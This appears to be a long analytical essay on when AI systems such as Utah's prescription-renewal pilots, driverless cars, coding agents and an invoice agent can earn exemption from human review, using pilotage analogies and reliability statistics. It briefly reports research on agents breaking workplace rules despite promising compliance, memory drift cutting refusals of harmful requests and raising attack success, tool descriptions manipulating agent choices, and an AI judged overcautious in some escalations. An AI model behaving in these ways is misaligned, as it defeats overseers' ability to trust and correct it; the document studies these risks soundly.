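Doctronic's two founders co-wrote its main evidence, a study of 500 urgent-care appointments held by video or phone. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its leading diagnosis did in 81%. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), these results convinced the founders that the system could renew prescriptions safely, and impressed the state's Department of Commerce.

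The measure of agreement was loose. The AI's and the clinician's diagnoses differed in about 95 cases, but their treatment plans differed in only four. In at least 91 cases, then, they disagreed about the most likely illness but had matching plans. That may be reasonable in urgent care, where several minor illnesses can have the same treatment, but it makes the 99.2% agreement on treatment plans weak evidence of good diagnosis.

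Renewals also differ from urgent care. An urgent-care patient has a new complaint, which the clinician can ask about on the spot. A renewal decision depends on what has changed since the last prescription, and a patient who renews a blood-pressure drug may feel well while their kidneys are slowly getting worse. In its own memorandum, the state describes long-term illness as the setting where a patient's history is most informative, and concedes that neither one check of Surescripts nor one conversation with an AI reliably captures that history.

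The study was evidence of general competence, whereas knowing a patient's medical record is like a ship master's knowledge of local waters. Surescripts shows which pills a pharmacy dispensed, but not the blood test that led a specialist to advise stopping them.

The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's medical record, or to arrange an appointment with a clinician for patients without one. It decided against this, partly because an estimated 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and these adults may most need an easier way to renew prescriptions. It recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records and note the reason if they decline.

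The memorandum's best argument for this choice is that doctors often lack the information too. Clinicians covering for a colleague may approve a queue of renewals without looking closely at recent tests. Most states, including Utah, also let pharmacists supply an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. But the memorandum acknowledges that a pharmacist at least sees the patient and may remember them. Utah also limits a pharmacist's emergency refill to 30 days or the amount last dispensed.

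### The medical board's objection

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, asked for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter signed by eleven of its fourteen members. They had learned of the agreement only after the service went live.

The board's medical argument was that each renewal is also a check-up, when a doctor can adjust the dose, look for side effects and make sure the drug is still working. Without that, a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The Stanford summary adds that doctors use an expiring prescription to bring patients in, and may then find an unrelated problem.

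The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it fell short on safety. It also invited the board to help assess the results.

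This was a good reason not to stop phase one, but it did not answer the objection to the later phases. The board was worried about renewals without a doctor, and the purpose of phase one is to decide whether to allow them. The board's argument is also incomplete, because it compares the AI with a doctor who reassesses the patient every time. If many doctors approve renewals from a queue, the AI's list of questions might be more thorough than the check it replaces. To settle this, the state would need to measure how carefully Utah doctors review ordinary renewals, and neither letter contains figures on that.

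Doctronic's founders took the comparison further and called the status quo the biggest risk, citing 125,000 deaths a year in the US from patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Easier renewals could prevent only some of these deaths. One founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription, and his examples of friction include the price of the drug, which a quicker renewal doesn't lower.

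Doctronic's founders accept that an exemption must be earned. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing* quotes their promise to "earn the right to operate fully autonomously by proving that we should". The board's complaint also led the state to change how it judges that proof. The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the AI office, and outside evaluators approved by the office will vet new proposals.

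### Five months of results

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* report the main figures:

| What the AI did | Share of requests | What the doctors thought |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 72% | The first doctor agreed in 91% of cases |
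| Passed the case to a doctor | 28% | The doctor agreed in 69% of cases and found the AI too cautious in 31% |

When the first doctor did not agree to a renewal, it was because they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second doctor then looked at the case. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one doctor thought the AI had gathered enough information to justify the renewal.

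The 97% figure makes the system look better than it is, because only the disputed cases got a second opinion. A second doctor would probably have questioned some of the renewals that the first one accepted. Both doctors also relied on information that the AI had collected. If it failed to ask about a symptom and the record looked complete, both doctors could miss the omission.

Even taken at face value, the results include about 2 requests in every 100 for which the AI recommended a renewal and neither doctor was satisfied. In phase one, somebody checks before those patients get the drug, but in phase two the pharmacy could fill the prescription before anyone checks. How much this matters depends on the drug, and the early disagreements seem to have been mild. At about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* listed the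 reported disagreements as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, and the office had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, also reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is a fairer standard than perfect agreement, since doctors differ on hard cases. But the sample was small, and the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, so they were no more independent than a shipowner writing a reference for a master. The state has since begun an independent review.

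Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more drugs, but the office welcomed the system's caution and was in no hurry to reduce it. Any scheme of this kind will face the same choice, because an AI that passes fewer cases to doctors would be more useful but would also approve kinds of cases that its record does not yet include.

The pilot was still in phase one when Fierce Healthcare described it in August 2026. The agreement's first term ran until October 2026, and the state has to make a new decision to continue beyond that.

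### Utah's other pilots

Utah has signed similar agreements with other companies, and its agreement with Legion Health sets a pass mark, which Doctronic's does not. Legion Health's system renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants, but not controlled substances or antipsychotics. According to a summary by the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with the system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review in advance, and then on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. The state then moves to monthly samples.

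Doctronic's early results would have failed Legion's first test, even with the help of the second doctor. The comparison is rough, because the two companies handle different drugs and may count agreement differently. But it shows how much the pass mark matters, since 91% could be a promising start under one company's terms and a clear failure under the other's.

Nolla Health goes further than either, because its system writes first prescriptions. It treats non-severe acne in adults, using only topical products. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the pilot's three stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription. For the next 500, the AI issues the prescriptions and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample. The pilot began in September 2026 and runs until October 2027.

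Nolla needs fewer supervised cases than Doctronic, even though starting a treatment is a bigger decision than continuing one. This makes sense if the state is relying on Nolla's narrow scope. The system chooses from treatments that people approved in advance, and a badly chosen acne cream is unlikely to do lasting damage. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier cases.

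The state approved two more pilots at about the same time. August AI will renew routine prescriptions and Expect Fitness will design pelvic-floor exercise plans, but neither pilot had begun by early October. Vaidya (2026) wrote in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that the three new pilots could eventually provide care without human review. For Nolla, only the review before a prescription goes out could end, because the weekly sample continues. The state's slides for the board mention about 40 further proposals.

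### Driverless cars in California

California has gone further with cars than Utah has with prescriptions. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three permits in turn. The first lets a company test with a safety driver who can take over, the second lets it test with nobody at the wheel, and the third allows public use. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides separately whether the company may carry paying passengers.

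A permit covers a named company and only the areas and conditions that the DMV has approved. In 2025 the DMV drafted new rules that would require at least 50,000 test miles for a car before its maker moves to the next stage, much as a port requires a minimum number of trips before it exempts a ship master from pilotage.

The state has also revoked a release from human checks. In August 2023 the commission let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, run paid driverless taxis in San Francisco around the clock. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

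The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, mainly on the grounds that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had not initially shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this. British ports can withdraw a PEC on similar grounds, since false information from the holder undermines the rest of the record.

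The DMV let Cruise keep its permit to test with safety drivers, which returned the company to an earlier stage instead of banning it. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Waymo, which kept its permits, now has the strongest record of any system discussed here. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared the crash rates of its driverless cars in four cities with those of human drivers in the same areas (*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, 2025). Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury. The researchers worked for Waymo, but crashes are hard to hide, and companies must report them to the federal government.

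A low crash rate can hide a specific fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. Human drivers make that mistake too, but a fault in shared software can affect every car in the fleet.

The comparison with human drivers shows that a Waymo car is safer than an ordinary driver, but not how many more crashes a safety driver would have prevented. Ports face the equivalent of that second question when they ask what a pilot adds to a ship with a PEC holder.

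### Coding agents

Nobody issues permits for coding agents. By default, a tool such as Anthropic's Claude Code needs the user's approval for many kinds of action, including changing a file or running a command, but the user can turn on automatic approval at any time.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) reports that more experienced Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval more often. Among people who had used Claude Code fewer than about 50 times, roughly 20% of sessions ran this way, compared with over 40% among those who had reached about 750 sessions.

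Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. In Feng and colleagues' terms, this was a shift from approver towards observer, although users could still take over.

The agent may have earned this exemption from some users through good work, but the figures show only what users did, and other explanations also fit. Users may have learned to give clearer instructions or grown tired of clicking, and those who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions.

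Users who release an agent this way rely mostly on their memory of earlier sessions. Full automatic approval also covers far more than those sessions did. A programmer who has watched an agent fix a hundred small bugs may also let it work unchecked on a database it has never touched. An employer can prevent this by limiting which files and commands the agent can use and allowing automatic approval only within those limits.

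### Autonomous ships in Norway

Norway has come closest to applying pilotage exemption to a machine. Each owner of an autonomous ship has to apply for permission, because Norway's rules do not exempt these ships as a class.

Nobody had done so by the end of 2025, so the Norwegian authorities had not yet had to decide what evidence would be enough. The usual evidence for a PEC is hard to apply to an autonomous ship because it concerns a named officer. The ship could make the same passages with a pilot watching, but the authorities would still have to decide whether the record belongs to that ship, to its software, or to every ship that runs the same software.

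## How long a clean record is long enough?

Suppose the bookkeeper has checked 250 payments prepared by the invoice agent, as many cases as Utah's pilot requires in its first phase, and found no mistakes. The agent could still have an error rate of about 1.2%. At 20,000 payments a year, that would mean about 240 wrong payments.

### What a clean record rules out

Let p be the chance that the agent gets any one payment wrong, and assume for now that the payments are independent. The chance of n correct payments in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p were 5%, the agent would complete 250 clean payments about three times in a million attempts. If p were 0.1%, it would do so 78% of the time.

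Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the error rate that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than a few dozen cases, this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits the bound to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). In safety tests of AI models, showing a failure rate below 1% takes 299 clean trials, and showing a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995.

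| Clean record | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 24 trips, as Orkney requires for a PEC | 11.7% |
| 250 cases, as in Utah's first phase | 1.2% |
| 1,250 cases, as in Utah's first two phases | 0.24% |
| 20,000 crossings, as Alfred's master had made | 0.015% |

The 95% describes the method, not the chance that this agent is below the limit. To work out that chance, the firm would also need to know how likely it was, before the trial, that the agent was above the limit.

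### How ports manage with 24 trips

Twenty-four trips without an accident show almost nothing about a master's accident rate. A master who had an accident on one trip in a hundred would still have a 79% chance of completing 24 trips without one, though that rate is about 55 times the average for piloted ships in Norway from 2014 to 2016, which was 0.18 per 1,000 voyages. Having a pilot on board during those 24 trips makes an accident even less likely. To show that a master's accident rate was below the Norwegian average, a port would need about 16,600 accident-free trips. The average French PEC holder, who made 179 trips in 2011, would take 93 years to complete them.

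Alfred's master had made about 20,000 crossings, and his record before the grounding put his accident rate below 0.15 per 1,000. Even counting the grounding, he had one serious accident, or 0.05 per 1,000 crossings. By accident rate alone, he still looked better than the Norwegian average, and only the ship's tracks showed how close he came to the rocks.

So ports rely on the licence, the examination and long experience of what people who qualify can do, and have never proved a master safe by counting trips. Exempted ships make tens of thousands of voyages a year in Norway alone, so the authorities there know roughly how well a newly exempted officer will do. The qualifying trips help the pilot find out whether a particular officer is an exception. Two dozen passages can be enough for that, because an officer who turns late or misjudges the tide will probably do it on several of them.

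A firm can easily copy the last step because the bookkeeper makes corrections far more often than losses occur. If she corrects 8 of 250 payments, the true correction rate is probably between 1.4% and 6.2%, which is already precise enough to be useful.

An agent has no obvious equivalent of a licence, but one candidate is the record of earlier systems. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated how much confidence such a record should give someone who starts with no opinion. If a method has produced n successful products out of n, the chance that the next one will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five good versions of a model, the sixth would therefore have an 86% chance of being good. Even that figure holds only if the new version is comparable to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to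 measure how similar two pieces of software are.

A developer's working methods are weaker evidence. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found it astonishing that engineers still disagreed about how much reliability they could claim for software built to IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard.

A hard enough examination can do more. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests conditions that an organisation could set before it widens an agent's powers, including tests under stress and on unfamiliar kinds of case, a minimum period of observation, and no critical violations.

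The best substitute for a licence may be a simple safeguard outside the agent. If the bank's software refuses any payment above €500 or to an unapproved account, the firm can test that rule thoroughly without understanding the AI model. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) similarly argues that a driverless car's backup system, if it only has to bring the car to a safe stop, can be simple enough to verify by conventional methods.

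### Why 250 cases may count for fewer

The bound assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If she catches only half, 250 apparently clean payments give an upper bound of 1.2% on the rate of errors she would catch, and about 2.4% on the true error rate. In general, the upper bound on the true error rate is about 3/(qn), where q is the share of errors she catches and n is the number of payments.

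The firm can measure q by planting errors. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes a test in which reviewers receive materially wrong proposals, and the system blocks these proposals before they can take effect. By the same formula, if the bookkeeper catches all 30 planted errors, her catch rate is probably at least 90%, and the limit for the agent rises only from 1.2% to 1.3%. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. She will probably notice an invoice with an extra zero, but perhaps not one with last year's bank details.

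Similar cases also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Suppose the 250 payments are ten monthly invoices from each of 25 suppliers, and an agent that gets a supplier's first invoice right always gets the other nine right. The record is then equivalent to 25 independent cases, and the limit is 11.3%.

Errors can also come in runs. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a model in which one failure changes the chance that the next attempt will fail. If half of all errors are followed immediately by another error, the same number of errors falls into fewer runs, with longer clean stretches between them. A clean record of 250 payments then gives a limit of about 2.3%, almost twice the standard figure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which develops similar bounds for agents that work through many steps,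 warns that audits do not test the assumptions behind such bounds.

Rare, severe failures are a more serious problem. An agent that empties the firm's account once in every 10,000 payments has a 97.5% chance of making 250 payments without doing so. Some failures also happen only under certain conditions. If nobody sent a fraudulent invoice during the trial, the agent's clean record puts no limit on how often it would pay one.

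Finally, a firm can get a clean record by trying often enough. An agent with a 1% error rate has an 8% chance of making 250 payments in a row without an error. If a firm tries twenty such agents, there is an 82% chance that at least one will do so, and the firm may then pick that one as the best. A single agent will also get a run of 250 eventually if the firm restarts the count after every error, and this takes about 1,130 payments on average. A firm that compares several agents should therefore test the winner again on new cases, and whoever grants the exemption should ask how many attempts came before the clean one.

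### The limits of operational testing

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents, in aircraft and other systems where a software failure could kill people. The usual requirement for critical aircraft systems was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini showed that if a tester starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for some period without failure, the tester should give it only an even chance of running that long again without failure. By the same reasoning, 250 clean payments give about an even chance that the next 250 will be clean. On this evidence alone, a tester would have to observe a billion hours of safe running to expect an even chance of a billion more.

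Testing many copies at once still takes too long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper from the same year, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running together, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied the clean-record formula to cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show they were no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries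 and ordinary crashes are common enough that a few million miles without either could be enough.

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026, so the distance is now achievable. However, those cars were already in service, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what a company could prove before release. Their objection to relying on test driving alone still holds, because the public bears the risk while the company collects the evidence.

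Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process each one quickly, and it could matter a great deal for agents. If a system gets one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing they calculated for a fast aircraft system fall to 1.32 years. An invoice agent is somewhat like this. No master can make 16,600 trips for an examination, but a firm could test the agent on 16,600 old invoices within days, with the bank connection switched off.

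The difficulty is then knowing whether each answer is right. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that faster computers had made very large tests possible, but that the doubts were now about the test equipment and how the results were judged. The firm would have to compare the agent's payments with those it actually made, some of which may have been wrong. Old invoices also cannot include next year's suppliers or a new kind of fraud. Replaying them is still worthwhile because it can reveal a common fault in a day. The firm can then focus the live trial on what the old files lack.

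### Counting what the firm already knew

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which is how likely each possible error rate seemed before the trial. It then gives more weight to the rates that would have made the observed record likely.

Suppose a firm starts by treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n clean payments, the probability that the true rate is above p is (1 − p)^(n + 1). After 250 clean payments, the firm can be 95% sure that the rate is below 1.2%, which is almost the same as the standard limit.

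Suppose the firm has good reason to be as confident as if it had already seen 499 clean payments, perhaps because a very similar firm has used the same agent. The exponent becomes 750, and the limit falls to 0.4%. But the limit was already 0.6% before the trial, so most of the firm's confidence came from the prior. If the other firm turns out to be less similar than it looked, the firm loses its grounds for most of that confidence.

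Clean records are especially poor at separating two low error rates. Kaur compares a model that fails once in 1,000 trials with one that fails half as often. If both seemed equally likely at first, 520 clean trials only reduce the chance that it is the worse model from 50% to about 44%. A single failure would be stronger evidence than all 520 clean trials. The reverse is true at higher failure rates. If the worse model failed in 1% of trials and the better one half as often, 520 clean trials would be stronger evidence than one failure.

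Few people can honestly say how likely they think every possible failure rate is, so Strigini, Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as being 90% sure that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering target. Many priors fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

Call the target ε, the prior confidence in it θ, and the rate that the assessor wants to rule out p. With no failures, the worst case puts all the good possibilities exactly at ε and all the bad ones just above p, where a clean record has the most trouble telling them apart. After n clean cases, confidence that the rate is at or below p is then at least:

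θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

For the invoice agent, let the target be 1 error in 10,000 payments, and suppose the firm wants 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000:

| Confidence beforehand that the agent meets the target | Clean payments needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |
| Standard formula, no prior | 2,995 |

The length of clean record required depends heavily on how confident assessors already are that the system is safe. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the 275 million miles from the RAND report fall to 69 million if assessors start out 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, and rise to 476 million if they start out 10% confident.

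Under this method, a single failure greatly increases the mileage required. For a stricter claim of about 4 deaths per billion miles, the formula requires about 186 million miles with no deaths, again with 90% prior confidence. After one death, Zhao and colleagues calculate that it requires 3.88 billion. The method also never supports a claim of a death rate below the original target, however long the clean record, because the assessor stated no belief about lower rates.

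Someone who wants the exemption might simply claim 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues say the figure should be based on how many similar systems with similar evidence turned out to be as good as hoped. There is little such history for a model released last month, so a firm should probably use a low figure unless its confidence rests on something like the bank's payment limit.

### A test that allows some errors

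Requiring a perfect record also rules out many agents that are good enough. If the firm would accept an error rate of 0.5%, an agent with exactly that rate still has a 71% chance of making at least one error in 250 payments. A firm that rejects such an agent will either lose a useful agent or be tempted to restart the count.

A sequential test avoids this by updating a score after every case. Suppose the firm considers an error rate of 0.5% acceptable and 2% unacceptable. The score starts at 1. Each correct payment multiplies it by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015, because a good agent is slightly more likely than a bad one to get a payment right. Each error multiplies it by 0.005/0.02, or a quarter. The firm grants the exemption if the score reaches 20.

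| Errors so far | Payments needed to reach 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 198 |
| 1 | 290 |
| 2 | 382 |

The firm can also end the trial if the score falls to 1/20, which would happen if the agent made three errors in its first 79 payments.

If an agent's true error rate is 2%, its score has no tendency to grow, because each payment multiplies it on average by 0.98 × 1.015 + 0.02 × 0.25, which is just under 1. Ville's inequality, which *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) explains, then guarantees that the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This holds even if the manager checks the score after every payment and stops as soon as it is high enough. A manager who stops early in this way with an ordinary test will grant too many exemptions.

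*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends scores of this kind to audits in which testers choose their next cases after seeing earlier results. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robotics, reports that one sequential test cut the trials needed to compare two robot control policies by up to 32%.

Several schemes for agents use a simpler rule based on blocks of work. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent can gain autonomy in a skill when people have corrected a small enough share of its recent outputs and a person authorises the change. It loses autonomy automatically if the correction rate rises too far. This rule tolerates occasional errors, but an agent given repeated chances can again qualify by luck. An agent that needs correcting on 5% of payments has a 28% chance of needing at most one correction in a block of 50. Over five blocks, it has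 an 81% chance of doing so at least once. The person who authorises the change should therefore look at all the blocks, including those the agent failed.

### How low the error rate has to be

None of these methods can determine what error rate a firm should accept, because that depends on how much harm an error does, whether anyone can reverse it, and how many cases the agent handles.

Suppose the firm is willing to lose an average of €1,000 a year to the agent's errors in each of two kinds of payment. A wrong payment on a small invoice averages €200, of which the firm usually recovers €160. A wrong payment on a large one-off invoice costs €50,000, and the firm recovers none of it.

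| | Small invoices | Large one-off payments |
|---|---|---|
| Payments a year | 20,000 | 200 |
| Loss per error, after recovery | €40 | €50,000 |
| Acceptable error rate | 1 in 800 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Clean payments needed | About 2,400 | About 30,000 |
| Time to collect them | 6 weeks | 150 years |

If the firm could not recover money from small mistakes, the acceptable error rate for small invoices would fall to 1 in 4,000, and the trial would take about seven months.

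Volume has a less obvious effect. If the firm handled ten times as many small invoices and still wanted to lose no more than €1,000 a year, the agent would have to be ten times as reliable. It would need ten times as many clean payments to prove it, but would also collect them ten times as fast, so the trial would still last six weeks. The time in years is always about three times the loss per error divided by the acceptable yearly loss. (The bookkeeper would, of course, have ten times as much to check.)

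Aviation's one-in-a-billion standard comes from the same kind of calculation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that if 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, a system that meets this standard still has about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophic failure across the fleet, and each aircraft has many such systems.

An average is also the wrong measure if a single error could ruin the firm, so the firm should not expect any clean record to be long enough for its large payments. It could permanently require the bookkeeper's approval for these, much as Victoria refuses exemptions for tankers longer than 185 metres. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, similarly proposes that some actions always need approval, and that an agent gains autonomy over the rest one class at a time. Evidence from one class does not count towards another, so 2,400 clean payments on small invoices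 would not help exempt the agent from approval on large ones.

The firm could also raise the limit in stages. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* includes this option among its conditions. The limit might start at €500 and move to €1,000 after a clean trial. Each new limit would need its own trial, longer than the last because a single error would cost more. Eventually the next trial would take longer than the firm was willing to wait, and the limit would stay where it was.

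## Does the record still count after the model or its environment changes?

A port can let a PEC run for a year or more because it belongs to one person, whose skills and habits change slowly. An AI agent can change overnight. If the firm replaces the model inside its invoice agent, the agent may keep its name, but the 2,400 clean payments in its record came from a model the firm no longer uses.

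### What holds the exemption?

In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) divide an agent into three parts: the model, the material its owner loads into it (a role description, memories and standing rules), and the format in which it receives its tasks. The invoice agent has a fourth part, its tools.

Some researchers consider an agent the same after its model changes. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) treats the agent as its identity, memory and code, which suits a user who wants an assistant to pick up half-finished work on a new model. *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (2026) defines identity by a digest, a short string computed from a separate file that describes the agent. An auditor can then confirm which agent it is, no matter how much it has learned since.

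These definitions help establish who owns an agent and who is responsible for it, but they do not show that it will still pay invoices correctly. A record applies only to the combination of model, instructions, tools and memory that produced it, so the exemption should belong to that whole combination.

Taken strictly, this would end the exemption every day, because the agent's memory changes with each job. The firm therefore has to decide which changes matter. Several recent experiments show how much changing each part can affect the agent's behaviour.

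### What a change in each part can do

Kang and colleagues gave three models the same role description and the same memories of resisting pressure to cut corners. They then tested each model in 96 workplace scenarios, where it had to choose whether to follow a rule and then faced an objection to its choice. Gemma broke the rules in 2.9% of runs, DeepSeek in 5.5% and GLM in 6.2%. Replacing Gemma with GLM would have more than doubled the violations, while swapping GLM and DeepSeek made no measurable difference. When asked beforehand, every model promised strong compliance in every run, so their answers did not reveal these differences.

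Those swaps were between different developers' models, but updates within one family can also make results worse. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, asked successive models to grade how well a passage answered a search query. With one set of instructions, moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut exact agreement with human graders from 56% to 36%. With another set, the same upgrade raised agreement from 39% to 45%. A firm therefore cannot judge a new model separately from the instructions the model will be given.

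A better average can also hide new mistakes. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with the human graders more often than version 3.1 did, but it misgraded 5.7% of the cases that 3.1 had graded correctly. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call such cases negative flips. In one of their examples, the older Qwen model correctly chose the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its generally better successor chose the howler monkey.

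Sheng and Lu looked for a warning sign, such as low confidence, that would reveal these cases as they happened, but none worked across all tasks and updates. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model, which produced a clear net gain in only one of the three examples they discuss. Their models were small, and the newest dates from 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to today's best models.

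Changing an agent's instructions can affect its performance even when the model stays the same. In April 2026, after weeks of internal testing had found no harm, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's standing instructions that limited the length of its messages. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line four days after adding it.

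Memory can change an agent's behavior without anyone deciding to change it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a coding agent accumulated strategies from its earlier work. Its model stayed the same, but its refusals of harmful requests fell by 45%, and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

A new model may also use the old model's notes less well. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, had two small models read each other's summaries of past events. Accuracy rose by about 10 points when one model read the other's summaries, and fell by about 13 points in the reverse direction. Accuracy barely changed when the models stored facts in a fixed format, such as a project, a deadline and a date. Rewriting the inherited summaries never restored 90% of the new model's normal performance, but going back to the original history did so in 34 of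 48 cases in one direction. A firm should therefore keep the original invoices and emails as well as the agent's notes on them.

### How long a version lasts

A firm that uses Google's Flash line of fast, low-cost models might face an upgrade every four or five weeks, judging by Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that Google was still speeding up its releases, with a model called Gemini 4 Neon.

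The invoice agent needed six weeks to build its record of 2,400 clean payments. A firm that always moved to the newest Flash model and restarted the count each time would never complete one.

The firm can instead choose one version and stay with it, at least until the provider retires it. This is harder to guarantee when the model runs on somebody else's computers. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) warns that providers may change these models without notice, and advises users to log the model's identifier with every decision. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a possible case of this, where a database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed one test the next day. A hidden change could explain the failure, but so could ordinary variation in the model's answers.

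### When the work changes instead

An agent's record can go out of date even if the firm freezes every part of the agent, because other people change the software the agent uses.

In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) renamed some of the fields in an agent's tools, added outdated examples to the descriptions and placed similar tools alongside them, without changing what the original tools did. After these edits, a small Qwen model failed 22 tasks it had previously got right in a set of 300, and 45 in a set of 200. Simple software that checked the form of each request could detect 65 of the 67 failures.

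A tool description that is wrong but causes no error message is harder to detect. In *AgentPerturb* (2026), replacing the description did more damage to one model than removing a tool. Advertising can also influence an agent. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that adding one sentence of self-praise to a tool's description made two models use it more than seven times as often as an identical tool without that sentence. If the accounting package gains a "quick pay" function with an enthusiastic description, the agent may start using it instead of the one the firm tested.

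The requests an agent receives can also come to differ from those it was tested on, which is called distribution shift. New kinds of invoice may arrive, the mix of familiar kinds may change, or the right answer may change, as when a supplier switches banks.

Even if the agent stays the same, a change in the mix of invoices is enough to make a good record a poor guide to its future error rate. The agent's error rates here are the same as before, 1 in 1,000 for regular suppliers and 20 in 1,000 for new ones. If new suppliers sent 2% of the invoices during the trial, the overall error rate was about 1.4 in 1,000. If they send 20% in December, it rises to 4.8 in 1,000.

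The firm can watch for this by comparing each month's invoices with those from the trial by size, purpose and how many come from new suppliers. For seasonal work, the same month of the previous year is a better comparison. The firm can do this without judging whether any payment was right, so it can notice a change before it finds any errors. The comparison won't show whether the correct way to handle an invoice has changed, which the firm can find only by checking actual payments.

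If the error rate rises, the firm still has to find out why. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) studied agents that worked through a long stream of emails. Unsafe behaviour increased over time in agents both with and without memory, so the emails must have become harder to handle safely. To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers gave the same test cases to copies of the agent with different amounts of memory.

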